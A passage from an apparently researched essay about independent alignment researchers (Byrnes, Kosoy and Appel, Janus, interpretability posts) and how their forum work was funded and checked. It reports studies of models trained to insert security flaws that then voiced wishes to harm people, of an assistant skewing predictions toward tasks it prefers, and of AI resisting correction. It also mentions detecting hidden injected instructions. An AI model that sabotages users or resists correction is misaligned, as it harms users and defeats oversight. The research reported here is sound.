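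Byrnes's route into alignment was much less risky than Wentworth's because he never gave up one income before he had another. It suited someone who had a family and could not move. But he needed a job that left him enough time and energy to write, and he pointed out that some jobs don't. He also found hobbies like this exhausting, and he did this one unpaid for two years.

### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes works on how to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe if its developers copy the way the human brain learns. He uses AGI to mean a machine that can learn and reason across as wide a range of subjects as the most capable people. In his view, most human intelligence comes from one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex. He believes this algorithm is more powerful than today's language models and that someone will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent it. The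 developers would then have to write a reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens so that the AI learns what to seek. They can correct a bad reward function by trial and error while the AI is weak, but a mistake could be catastrophic once the AI is powerful enough to resist correction. Byrnes wants them to be able to look up how to write a good reward function before then.

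Byrnes has considered two general plans. The first is to plant particular desires in the AI, such as a wish to follow the law. He worries that these desires might not survive as the AI keeps learning and forms new concepts. The second is to work out how innate human drives such as compassion and respect for norms arise in the brain, then build something similar into the reward function. This could work in principle, since some people turn out wise and kind. But human drives may produce good behaviour only in creatures that think at human speed and live in a society where no one is too powerful. The plans correspond roughly to the "controlled" and "social-instinct" AGI that he discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*.

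In December 2025 Byrnes wrote that both plans had severe problems, which may or may not be solvable, and that he had no better ideas. He compared the year's work to wading through waist-deep mud. He planned to keep going in 2026 until he solved the problem, proved that it had no solution, or at least made progress toward one or the other. An account this frank is more useful to a funder than a confident progress report, but it still doesn't provide an outside measure of his progress.

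The value of the research depends partly on what kind of AI arrives first. Byrnes expects language models to stop improving before they reach AGI, but admitted in the same review that they were still improving. He also argued, more cautiously, that nobody knows what form AGI will take and very few people are preparing for a brain-like one. That argument holds even if he is wrong about language models, but it gets weaker the closer they come to AGI. Arb Research (2025) gave both the social-instinct approach and natural abstractions an entry in its yearly review of technical AI safety. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so inclusion does not mean they tested either idea.

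Votes don't help much in judging this kind of work. In July 2026 Byrnes posted detailed notes on alignment through human-like social drives, an estimated 42-minute read. They had 74 points on his profile page at GreaterWrong, an independent site that displays LessWrong's posts, while a six-minute post about language models a month later had 382. Similarly, the most popular post on Wentworth's GreaterWrong profile in the months before July 2025 was a general essay, *Orienting Toward Wizard Power*, with 542 points. In May 2025 he offered a cash prize to get a technical question about natural latents settled.

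Byrnes credited Seth Herd, a colleague at Astera, with finding a critical mistake in a draft of two posts about social drives. Byrnes then rethought and completely rewrote them. A sceptical commenter's persistent questions led him to write two more posts. Wentworth worked independently and had no such colleague to read his drafts, although he did have collaborators.

Byrnes set out his main ideas in a series of 15 posts in 2022. Several people later told him they wanted to cite the series but could not, or would not, put Alignment Forum posts in a bibliography. In 2025 he converted it into a 200-page document and put it on a mainstream preprint server.

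## Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel: mathematics published on a forum, and who checks it

Soares found the gap in Wentworth's theorem because he could follow the mathematics and had many hours to spend on it. In August 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making, on the same forums. It was much longer, and far fewer readers could follow it. One of their papers on the theory passed peer review in 2025. For most of the time in between, funders and readers had to decide how much to trust proofs they had not checked themselves.

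### From computer vision to paid research

Kosoy describes herself as an autodidact. In an interview about the case for theoretical research, she told Will Petillo that she took a bachelor's degree in mathematics and then chose a career in software over academia. She worked mostly on computer vision, rose to manage research and development, and had her own start-up. She had no graduate training when she turned to alignment.

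Kosoy's interest began by chance, with a paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter that offered a mathematical way to think about AGI. Further reading led her to LessWrong and Yudkowsky's essays. The danger felt real to her only once she could express it mathematically. A utility function, which scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them, can represent any values, so she saw no mathematical reason why a very capable agent would care about people.

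Kosoy developed her own ideas in her free time and posted them on LessWrong. She was then invited to workshops and other events, and eventually MIRI offered to pay her for the research. She explained in a LessWrong comment that she was a MIRI research associate, which meant that MIRI funded her but did not employ her. She lived in Israel and, unlike Muehlhauser, did not move to California. Support from the LTFF later allowed her to do the research full time.

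In November 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Kosoy $100,000, the largest of the ten grants in that round. Oliver Habryka, who wrote the fund's public report on the grant, was more excited about it than any other in the round. He mentioned her dozens of posts and hundreds of comments on the Alignment Forum, but admitted that he did not fully understand her research agenda and had relied mainly on references. These came from researchers at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and a few independent ones, and were strongly positive. Not all of the researchers thought her work was the most promising in the field, but almost all thought somebody should fund it.

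Wentworth's guide treated public writing and trusted references as separate ways to convince the fund, and Kosoy had both. But the writing Habryka could judge himself was mostly her earlier research and her criticism of other people's posts. To assess the theory he was funding, he had to ask people who understood it better. A careful funder should do that, but his referees came from the small circle that already took this kind of work seriously.

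Asya Bergal, who stepped down as the fund's chair in 2023, named Kosoy in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* as one of seven public grantees who stood out to her. A funder's praise for its own grant is weak evidence that the mathematics is good. Another former fund manager commented on the post that managers relied heavily on personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants, so known applicants were much more likely to get money.

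Kosoy had been doing her research for years before a university took her on to do it. On her forum profile, she lists herself as research lead at CORAL, director of AI research at an Israeli organisation called ALTER, and a doctoral student at the Technion, a university in Haifa. She says her doctoral research is the same as her work for CORAL and ALTER.

### An agent that plans for the worst

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the world, gives each a probability, and shifts probability towards the ones that predict well. Most guarantees about such an agent assume that one of its hypotheses is true. That assumption is unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because the world contains the agent itself and other things at least as complicated.

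The list of hypotheses has to be more than partly right. Kosoy gave an example of why on the podcast AXRP, hosted by Daniel Filan (2022). Suppose an agent sees a 0 or a 1 every day. One of its hypotheses correctly describes the even days, but none of them describes the odd days. The agent may then fail to learn the pattern on the even days as well, because it scores each hypothesis on all the days together.

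Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis leave some things open. Instead of one probability distribution, the agent holds a set of them, all of which might describe the world. The set can fix what happens on even days and permit anything on odd ones. Decision theorists and economists had already studied such sets under the name of imprecise probability. The agent works out the lowest average reward that each action could bring under any distribution in the set, and then picks the action for which this figure is highest. If Ψ is the set and μ stands for any distribution in it, the value of an action *a* is

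*V*(*a*) = the minimum, over all μ in Ψ, of the expected reward of *a* under μ.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the opening post of the 2020 series, gives an example in which an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two worlds, but it doesn't know which and has no odds for either. In the world called COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In the world called REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails there, it earns 0.5 whatever it says.

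| Plan | Average reward in COPY | Average reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The infra-Bayesian agent always says "tails", which guarantees it an average of 0.5. A Bayesian agent that gave the two worlds equal odds would rate the first two plans equally, at 0.625. If it thought COPY even slightly more likely, it would choose the first plan and risk earning only 0.25. But if the world is COPY, the infra-Bayesian agent earns only half of what it could have.

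Following the plan is harder than choosing it. Suppose the coin lands heads. In COPY, saying "heads" earns 1 and saying "tails" earns 0, while in REVERSE HEADS the rewards are reversed. Each answer has a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to prefer "tails", even though its plan required that answer.

In Kosoy and Appel's remedy, the agent remembers what it stood to earn if the coin had landed tails. Under its plan, tails contributed 0.5 to the average in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Heads can add at most another 0.5, because it happens half the time. If the agent now says "heads", its totals are 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If it says "tails", they are 0.5 and 0.75. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails", as planned. This method requires the agent to keep an extra number with each distribution, and most of the difficulty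 of the 2020 posts comes from rebuilding probability theory around these more complicated objects.

The theory also had to cover Newcomb problems, in which somebody has predicted what the agent will do and arranged its surroundings accordingly. The posts used the "Nirvana trick", which gives the agent an infinite reward if it does something other than what the predictor expected. A world where the prediction is wrong can then never be the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor were always right. A later comment under the introduction described the trick as having started out as a "weird hack that happens to work" and said that it now followed directly from a more elegant version of the mathematics.

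### Five years from posts to proceedings

The 2020 series took five months to write. It began as an attempt to tidy up Kosoy's scattered posts on "incomplete models". When she and Appel worked through the details, the approach failed, and Kosoy then found the formulation that replaced it. Her earlier posts were open to every forum reader, but the problem came to light when a collaborator tried to write out the argument in full.

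The introduction credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and her co-author with typing everything up and filling out the proof sketches. It also thanks Alex Mennen for feedback that made the drafts much easier to understand, and two others for some help with editing. It does not credit any of these readers with checking the proofs.

Late in 2021, Kosoy and Appel built on this work by publishing a second theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, about how an agent should think of itself as part of the world. Kosoy illustrated the problem to Filan with the example of a towel thrown over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. The AI might take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever this happens, because an all-black picture is a very simple event from its point of view. A physicist would dismiss the idea, since nothing in physics singles out that camera.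 In the new theory, the agent's hypotheses describe the universe from outside, and the agent searches them for places where its own program is running.

An error in the first theory could have spread to the second. Kosoy was also working on an application to quantum mechanics, and told Filan she thought she could prove that it gave all the normal predictions. She said she had only sketched the proof and, except in some simple special cases, had not written out enough to be completely confident. A forum is a good place for unfinished claims like this, as long as people who repeat them also repeat the caveats.

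Four years and ten months after the first posts, Appel and Kosoy presented the refereed paper, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), at the Conference on Learning Theory, held from 30 June to 4 July 2025. The paper deals with an agent that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and has to learn as it goes. One of its examples is a household robot. Ordinary probabilities describe fairly well how the robot moves and what happens when it picks up a cup, but the people in the house are harder to predict and may change their behaviour because of what the robot did earlier. The robot can use precise probabilities for the cup and a set of possibilities for the people.

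The paper measures success by regret, the gap between what the agent earns and a benchmark. If *V*\* is the best worst-case reward per round that the agent could have secured by knowing the right hypothesis from the start, then after *T* rounds

regret = *T* × *V*\* − the agent's expected total reward.

In the coin game, *V*\* is 0.5 if the right hypothesis is that the world is one of those two. After 1,000 rounds the benchmark is 500, so an agent with expected earnings of 470 has a regret of 30. An agent learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because its average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. An agent with low regret also benefits if the world is better than the worst case. It earns at least about as much as the most optimistic true hypothesis on its list guarantees.

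Appel and Kosoy proved limits on regret for a broad class of such problems and improved on earlier results for two particular ones. In one, where the agent plays many separate episodes with a fixed number of possible states, the best previous limit grew with *T* to the power of two-thirds, while theirs grows with the square root of *T*. Over a million episodes, ignoring other factors, this lowers the limit from 10,000 to 1,000. Their limit rises faster with the number of states, so it is better only in long runs. They also note that their general upper and lower limits do not match, and that the algorithm takes too much computation to be practical. Whether a fast algorithm can do as well is an open question.

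This is a solid result by the normal standards of the field, but the paper proves different theorems from the 2020 posts, so anyone who wants to rely on a proof in those posts still has to read it. The paper runs to 83 pages in the proceedings, and conference referees work to a deadline, so they may not have checked every line.

The referees also did not have to decide whether the theory helps with alignment. The abstract does not mention alignment, and the introduction recommends the theory for robots, self-driving cars and investment portfolios. The researchers whom the LTFF consulted in 2020 thought the agenda was worth pursuing for the sake of alignment, but a grant reference did not require them to check the proofs line by line.

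### Who could have checked the proofs before 2025?

A mathematician who knew learning theory or imprecise probability could have checked the mathematics. Kosoy and Appel tried to find readers on the forum. They warned that nobody could read the series in one sitting, because each new concept depended on the ones before it. They organised a group to work through it on a chat server and invited people who knew the relevant mathematics to join the research.

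Most forum readers were unlikely to get that far. Before interviewing Kosoy in 2022, Filan asked people what they wanted to hear from her, and got the impression that many were putting off reading the posts because they looked too mathematical and the benefit was unclear. Less than two weeks before the episode came out, Rogers (2022) complained in *Infrabayesianism*, on a discussion site for category theorists, that AI safety had several advanced mathematical frameworks "only currently accessible to a small number of people". Rogers was passing on an advertisement for someone to write teaching material about infra-Bayesianism.

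Other people tried to pay for an explanation. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that also makes grants, lists £9,600 for a three-month project to summarise Kosoy's theory. In 2023 somebody on LessWrong offered $500 to anyone who could explain it in the language of game theory. The introduction to the 2020 series now includes advice that beginners start instead with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, because the notation in the series is obsolete. Gelb first teaches the standard theory of learning by reward, then generalises it. A rewrite like this is also useful for checking the theory, since someone who has to explain each step may notice one that doesn't follow.

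*A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, a long assessment, appeared on the forum in February 2023, two and a half years after the first posts. It has 109 points in the list of later posts that LessWrong displays under the introduction. The announcement of the 2025 paper has 81, slightly fewer than the post offering $500 for an explanation. These scores don't show which of the proofs anyone had verified.

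A referee from decision theory could also have pointed out earlier work straight away. Kosoy acknowledged to Filan that an equivalent of the theory's update rule, which keeps an agent loyal to its plan, had already appeared in a paper by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler. She and Appel still made a contribution of their own by expressing the rule in different mathematics, connecting it to machine learning and showing how it handled Newcomb problems. Self-taught researchers are more likely than most to miss earlier work, because nobody has made them read the literature of a neighbouring field.

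Journals and forums both depend on unpaid readers, but a journal editor can ask such a specialist for a report before the paper appears. On a forum, the same specialist has to come across the post, find it interesting and volunteer the time, so the person best able to criticize a post may never read it. This matters most for mathematics, because somebody has to understand a proof to check it, whereas other people can rerun an experiment if its author publishes the code.

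### The attempt to review forum posts

In February 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret set out to learn whether the Alignment Forum could have proper reviews. They wrote in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* that they wanted a better idea of what peer review for alignment would look like. The project was unofficial, but members of the LessWrong team supported it.

Shimi distinguished forum comments from good peer review. In his call for posts, *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (2021), he wrote that, like many people, he mostly commented on posts close to his own research or used them as a starting point for his own ideas. A reviewer, by contrast, has to engage with the author's argument even if it is of no use to the reviewer. Shimi believed that reviews of this quality could improve research dramatically, give it some prestige and help newcomers navigate the field. He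 hoped eventually to write guidelines for an official review process.

Wentworth answered the same day. He thought the forum was right to tolerate half-formed ideas, and did not want every post to face a hostile examination. But he thought an author who was confident in a result should be able to ask for one, and that readers should give more credit to work that survived. He volunteered several of his own posts and said he would accept objections to their usefulness as well as to their proofs. Another reader worried that public reviews would upset some authors and discourage them from writing, and pointed out that academic reviews are usually private. Shimi did not want private reviews, but agreed that reviewers should tell authors before publishing a review.

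The first review dealt with *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo about what people could build with a trillion times as much computing power. The reviewers thought its importance depended mostly on whether anyone could get that much power soon. Kokotajlo replied that he neither assumed nor believed that anyone could. He was asking how much computing power advanced AI would need given the knowledge of 2020, and he treated when anyone would have it as a separate question.

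Kokotajlo thought that three careful readers had misunderstood what his argument rested on. Journal referees make mistakes like this too, but an author answers them in a letter to the editor, and the paper may already have been rejected by then. On the forum, Kokotajlo could reply in public, and anyone could compare the essay, the review and his answer.

Perret wrote the second review, on Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity*, an agenda for teaching AI systems what people ought to do. Following the format of the first, he summarized the work, described its hypotheses and judged its relevance to the field. He warned readers that his perspective would probably bias the review, even though Shimi and Collman had approved it.

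Neither review involved checking a long proof, so they are little evidence of how the forum would handle work like Kosoy and Appel's. Even so, each required three people to study the piece, agree on what it claimed and defend their reading afterwards, for little reward beyond the author's thanks. Reviewing every serious post this way would need far more volunteers, or money to pay reviewers.

### Do formal papers get better checks?

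Defenders of forum publishing can point to its speed, as Muehlhauser did in 2011. In the time a journal takes to consider a paper, a forum author can receive objections and publish a corrected version. An old post can also carry a warning, as the introduction to infra-Bayesianism does, while a journal article usually stays unchanged. Kosoy and Appel could hardly have submitted their first version to a learning-theory conference before they knew which parts mattered.

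Formal publication does not guarantee independent checking either. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one met his standard for openness about methods and data, though nine gave a serious account of their own limitations.

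This was a pilot for a larger study, and Navaie did all the coding himself. With only ten papers, the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%. His measure may also be too strict, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own result. The sample covered experimental subjects, such as training models on human feedback, so it provides no direct evidence about mathematics. The study does suggest that moving alignment research from forums to papers would not by itself make anyone repeat the work.

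Navaie's remedy is a code of eight principles, including independent verification, with a scoring system for publishers, funders and laboratories. He argues that alignment needs stricter standards than most AI research because it has to show that something terrible will not happen, and good average performance is poor evidence of that. He borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering the principle that safety claims need stronger evidence when failures would be worse and harder to reverse. He tested whether the scoring system was workable by applying it to eight papers. The scores had a reliability of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

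Under this principle, infra-Bayesianism can be held to a fairly lenient standard for now, because no one is relying on its theorems to run a dangerous machine. An undetected mistake would waste the time of the few people who build on them, and perhaps some of the LTFF's money. If a developer ever cited one of the theorems as a reason to trust a powerful AI, a group reading on a chat server would not be nearly enough checking.

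The delay matters more if dangerous AI is close. Kosoy told Petillo that it was probably still several decades away, and that any time gained through regulation would be best spent on theory. If she is right, the field can wait five years for a refereed paper. Many of her colleagues expect to have much less time, and for them a quick, partial check is more useful than a thorough one that comes too late.

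Jess Riedel, discussing a reviewed venue for alignment manuscripts, was willing to see worthwhile work "reviewed imperfectly if the alternative is they get reviewed nowhere". One proposal for making partial checks more honest is to have reviewers write their own abstract. Riedel explained that they can tell readers there how unsure they are. For a paper as long as Appel and Kosoy's, they could also list the proofs they had read.

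## Janus: a pseudonymous author known only by posts

In September 2022, a writer called Janus published the essay *Simulators* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It proposed a different way to think about language models, the programs that generate text by predicting it. Unlike Kosoy and Appel's work, whose difficult proofs a patient mathematician can check step by step, the essay contained no theorem and no new experiment.

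Janus mentions no degree, earlier job or legal name in the essay. Most of the people discussed so far lacked a particular qualification, but readers could not tell whether Janus lacked any. Besides the argument, they had a few clues in an opening note, where Janus said the work had been done at a company called Conjecture and thanked eight people by name for comments on drafts. Two of them, Evan Hubinger and Adam Shimi, were already well known on the forums.

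### Already employed

Conjecture was a new for-profit alignment company in London. In its April launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) reported venture capital from investors including Patrick and John Collison and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Most of its founders and early staff were former independent researchers or alumni of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open language models. Janus had also been around EleutherAI. *Janus*, a wiki entry archived at gwern.net, places the pseudonym's first appearance on the group's chat server in 2020, though the entry is partly a joke and also describes Janus as a made-up character.

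According to *Janus*, an index to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the blog introduced Janus on 19 September 2022 as a Conjecture employee, "pseudonym by request", who had developed Loom, a program for exploring alternative continuations of a text. So Janus did not get the job through the essay *Simulators*. Conjecture's founders had probably seen Janus's work at EleutherAI and could privately ask for anything else they wanted to know. The essay tested only whether strangers would take an argument seriously without knowing who had made it.

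### One model, many characters

A language model takes in some text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. To write, the program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process:

*x*ₜ₊₁ is drawn from *p*( · | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ).

Janus compared the rule *p* to the laws of physics and the text so far to the state of the world. Characters in the text, which Janus called simulacra, are like people living under those laws. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student rather than to the laws of physics. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT-3 is one character's mistake, and a different prompt might produce a character who answers correctly. Janus cited experiments in which changing only the prompt had greatly improved a model's scores.

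Janus argued that a model trained only to predict text can imitate an agent pursuing a goal, an oracle answering questions truthfully, a genie carrying out orders or a tool built for one task, without being any of them. Earlier writers on alignment had mostly imagined a powerful AI as one of these four types.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later published an example that helps distinguish the two views. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) had a model with only this predictive training continue a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. In the finished story, David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference.

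On Janus's view, David's behaviour depends on how the story opens. If a new opening made him a retired man who owed Linda a favour, he would probably praise her warmly, and the model would write this David as readily as the original. If the model were instead a single agent with its own goals, those goals should affect the story however it opens. A model whose goal was for people to be kind might make David generous, and one whose goal was to predict text accurately might steer the plot towards something repetitive.

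Janus's reason lay in how such models learn. For each token in an existing text, training imposes a penalty of

−log *p*(the token that actually came next).

If David lets Linda down in 70 out of 100 stories that begin this way, the model gets the lowest average penalty by giving that continuation a probability of 0.7. The penalty doesn't depend on the prediction's later effects, because the model's predictions don't change the text it sees during this training. Janus therefore saw no reason for the model to develop preferences about where a story goes, provided it had really learned the task it was trained on.

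Janus proposed a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals, and that only the model's own ability limits how skilfully those agents can pursue them. Even a harmless predictor could therefore be unsafe, because it could simulate a very capable agent with harmful goals.

The story of Linda and David cannot prove Janus right, because a single agent that cared only about playing every part well would write the same two versions of David. Janus considered this hidden agent an extra assumption with no evidence behind it. That is reasonable, but other people could read the same text and still assume the agent exists.

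### From forum votes to *Nature* and Anthropic

LessWrong's moderators featured *Simulators*, and one reader credited it with first interesting them in alignment. The site's users hold an annual vote on posts from the year before. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) listed the essay third after the nomination stage. Users then wrote reviews, some critical, and it came fifteenth of 168 eligible posts in the final vote (*Voting Results for the 2022 Review*), still a high place for a year with 5,330 posts.

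Janus also reviewed the essay, and the review won $100 in the first round of prizes listed in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*. Janus thought the essay "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things" but had given people words for them. Another reviewer first reacted to it with "well, yeah, duh", but later decided that having a name for the idea made it much easier to explain what was wrong with treating GPT as an agent.

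The idea reached a larger audience when Scott Alexander explained it on his blog in *Janus' simulators* (January 2023). Janus had written the original essay before ChatGPT came out. Alexander's post appeared two months after the release, when many of his readers had just used a language model playing a helpful assistant for the first time.

In May 2023 the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and his colleagues released *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, which *Nature* published later that year. They drew the same distinction between a simulator and its simulacra. They also pointed out that once a chatbot can send email, it matters less whether it is acting for itself or only playing a character who does. They developed the idea carefully, but they argued from analogy and did not test it. Publication in *Nature* is therefore evidence that editors and referees found the argument worthwhile,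 but not that it is correct.

Researchers could now cite *Nature* for the simulator framing. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) attributes it to Shanahan's paper, and *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) lists the *Nature* version among its references. Counting citations of the forum post would therefore miss Janus's influence on readers who learned of the idea from *Nature*.

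In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic cited the post as "janus, 2022", one of several sources for their persona selection model, and did not claim that the ideas were original. They proposed that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly talk to.

Unlike Janus, Marks and colleagues had experiments to discuss. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into code that users had asked for, and the model began to express a desire to harm people, even in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues suggest that the training made the model treat the Assistant as a character who would sabotage a user. The wider change doesn't occur when users in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, because a well-meaning assistant might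 write it too. Another team found a feature inside GPT-4o that was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning the feature up strengthened this kind of bad behaviour, and turning it down weakened it.

These results are good evidence that characters learned from ordinary text affect how a finished assistant behaves. They are weaker evidence for Janus's larger claim that the underlying model has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues leave that question open, and they warn that features a model has kept from its early training may be easier to interpret, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Janus gets credit in the citation for having the idea early, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

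### What does "simulator" rule out?

Oliver Habryka of LessWrong and the LTFF wrote the most critical of the long reviews. He thought the core thesis was wrong and had led many people to make confident mistakes. He understood a simulator as something that predicts a system by computing its state moment by moment, as a weather model does, and he doubted that GPT worked this way internally.

Janus drew on an essay in which Yudkowsky imagines a web page listing the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The person who made the list started with the primes and multiplied them. A model that reads the product first has to factorise it to predict what comes next, which is much harder than multiplying. Predicting text can therefore demand abilities that its writer never used.

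Janus's defenders replied that Habryka had misread the essay. They said that the simulation is the growing text, which each new token moves forward one step, and that the essay makes almost no claim about how the model chooses that token. This answers the objection about primes, but it leaves the thesis open to the objection that it has almost no content. Habryka pointed out that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also moves a game forward one step at a time. He asked what anyone learns about a system's behaviour from calling it a simulator.

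One defender pointed out that AlphaZero, given the first 20 moves of a Magnus Carlsen game, wouldn't continue like Carlsen because it was trained to win, whereas a text predictor should continue in the style it has been given. Another reader turned the thesis into a rule for models trained only to predict text: work out what sort of person or process probably produced the text so far, then guess what it would write next. He admitted that the rule fails for problems such as factorising large numbers. Habryka thought it mostly restated what the model had been trained to do. The rule is still useful to someone who expected an oracle, because it implies that a question in the style of a conspiracy forum will tend to get a conspiracy theorist's answer.

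Habryka also listed bad predictions he had heard from people who relied on the essay, including that language models could never outperform humans. Janus had argued against this in the essay itself, reasoning that a system able to predict everyone could exceed any one of them. But one piece of evidence for that argument was wrong, and it was one of the few claims in the essay that anyone could check against a number. Janus wrote that a system called the Decision Transformer had matched the best results in its field after learning from random behaviour. A researcher who had run those experiments commented that with only random data it achieved 4% of what it could with expert data. Janus's claim was still in the post more than a year later.

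### After reinforcement learning

Before companies release a predictive model as an assistant, they train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or other programs rate highly. A commenter complained that Janus had barely discussed this further training. Janus agreed that it was a very high priority and said a project at Conjecture was already studying it.

Janus's reply included a partial defence. A developer can reward good answers while also penalising the model for moving away from its original predictions. If *r*(*y*) is the reward for a text *y* and β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

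new probability of *y* ∝ *p*(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β).

When β is 1, the formula has the same form as updating a prediction on new evidence, so the result is still a simulator that has learned something about which character to play. Janus conceded that developers used much smaller penalties, such as a β of 0.001, which amounts to counting the same evidence 1,000 times. If two answers start out equally likely and one earns 0.01 more reward, that answer becomes about 1% more likely than the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.001. Developers also stop training long before the model reaches the optimum the formula describes, so the formula is a poor guide to the models people use.

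Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that promised to flip a coin. Heads meant that Claude would solve a problem about dice, and tails meant that it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue it in the user's voice. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before post-training usually stayed near even odds. A neutral simulator would also give roughly even odds, so the Assistant's preferences had apparently affected what the model wrote as the user.

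Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle whether the model has goals outside its characters. They had not noticed their persona model becoming less useful in 2025, even though developers greatly increased reinforcement learning, but they did not measure this. They expect that much more reinforcement learning could give a model goals that don't come from any character. Janus's account therefore fits the GPT-3 of 2022 better than the assistants that followed.

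### What a funder could learn

A funder who read *Simulators* in 2022 could tell that Janus had spent a lot of time with language models and had noticed something that many alignment researchers had missed. The comments showed that Janus could answer technical questions and concede a point. The essay was weaker evidence that Janus would finish a project on time. Janus finished it more than a year after first committing to write it, and introduced it as the first of a series without knowing how many more parts would follow.

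Experienced readers disagreed about whether the thesis was profound, obvious or false, so their opinions would not have settled the matter. With a conceptual post like this, a funder could instead ask the author for predictions before paying for the next stage, and good answers would have been better evidence than several hundred votes. The funder might have asked Janus which changes to a prompt would raise a model's score, or when reinforcement learning would make a model stop behaving as it had before.

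Using a pseudonym meant that Janus could not benefit from any degree or previous job, at least in public, and would make it harder to claim credit for the essay under another name. It also gave readers less information for judging Janus's later, stranger work, which included long, often apocalyptic conversations with Claude. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) collects replies from users of X, formerly Twitter, to someone who had asked what Janus was doing. One user found it thought-provoking but fundamentally entertainment, and another called it "engagement farming". The person who had asked was annoyed that Janus had let mystery build up in a thread before stating plainly that Claude's replies were unedited. Most readers had to trust that statement, and had no institution to complain to if it was false.

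A pseudonym can earn trust if the same person keeps using it. In late 2024 a LessWrong moderator rejected a comment on *Simulators* whose stated author was a Claude model operating a computer. He approved it a week later because Janus, who was supervising the model, vouched for it.

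## Sparse autoencoders: independent interpretability posts that became papers and jobs

Janus's readers had to trust that Claude's replies were unedited, but readers can check a post if its author publishes working code. Another pseudonymous LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, published working code with the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, which describes a way to see what a language model will predict before it has finished computing. The post is an early example of forum work on interpretability, the study of what a neural network's internal computations represent. In late 2022 and 2023, a series of posts about another interpretability method, the sparse autoencoder, led to a conference paper. Charitable funders supported at least three of its five authors.

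### The logit lens

GPT-2, the model in the 2020 post, converts each token of text into a list of numbers, 1,600 of them in the largest version. The list passes through 48 layers, and each layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table of numbers to get a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The token with the highest score is its best guess at what comes next. The logit lens applies this last step to the list from an earlier layer. If *h* is that list and *W* is the table, then

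scores at that layer = *W* × *h*, with *h* rescaled as it would be after the last layer.

The results often made sense. For a sentence beginning "We train GPT-3, an aut", the prediction partway through the model completed the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers corrected it to "autoregressive". After "model with 175", a middle layer predicted "million" and the last layer predicted a comma, but the right answer was "billion". In general, the earliest layers produced nonsense or a word of roughly the right type, and later layers improved on it. According to the post, the lens reveals only part of what the model is doing.

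The code was public, so other people could find where the method failed. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it worked badly on the GPT-Neo models and suggested a partial fix. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found two more models for which the lens, in over half the layers, often just returned the last token the model had read. Their version, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer so that the early guess matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It was more accurate than the original, and they also used it to detect instructions an attacker had hidden in a text, often with near-perfect accuracy.

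Belrose and colleagues cited the post under its author's pseudonym, as Anthropic later did with Janus. Teaching material from the Bau Lab, a university research group, calls the post the first attempt to interpret the internal workings of a GPT-like model. This is too generous, since the post mentions earlier research on which words such models attend to. But the method has lasted, and LessWrong authors were still linking to the post in July 2026.

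### Neurons with several meanings

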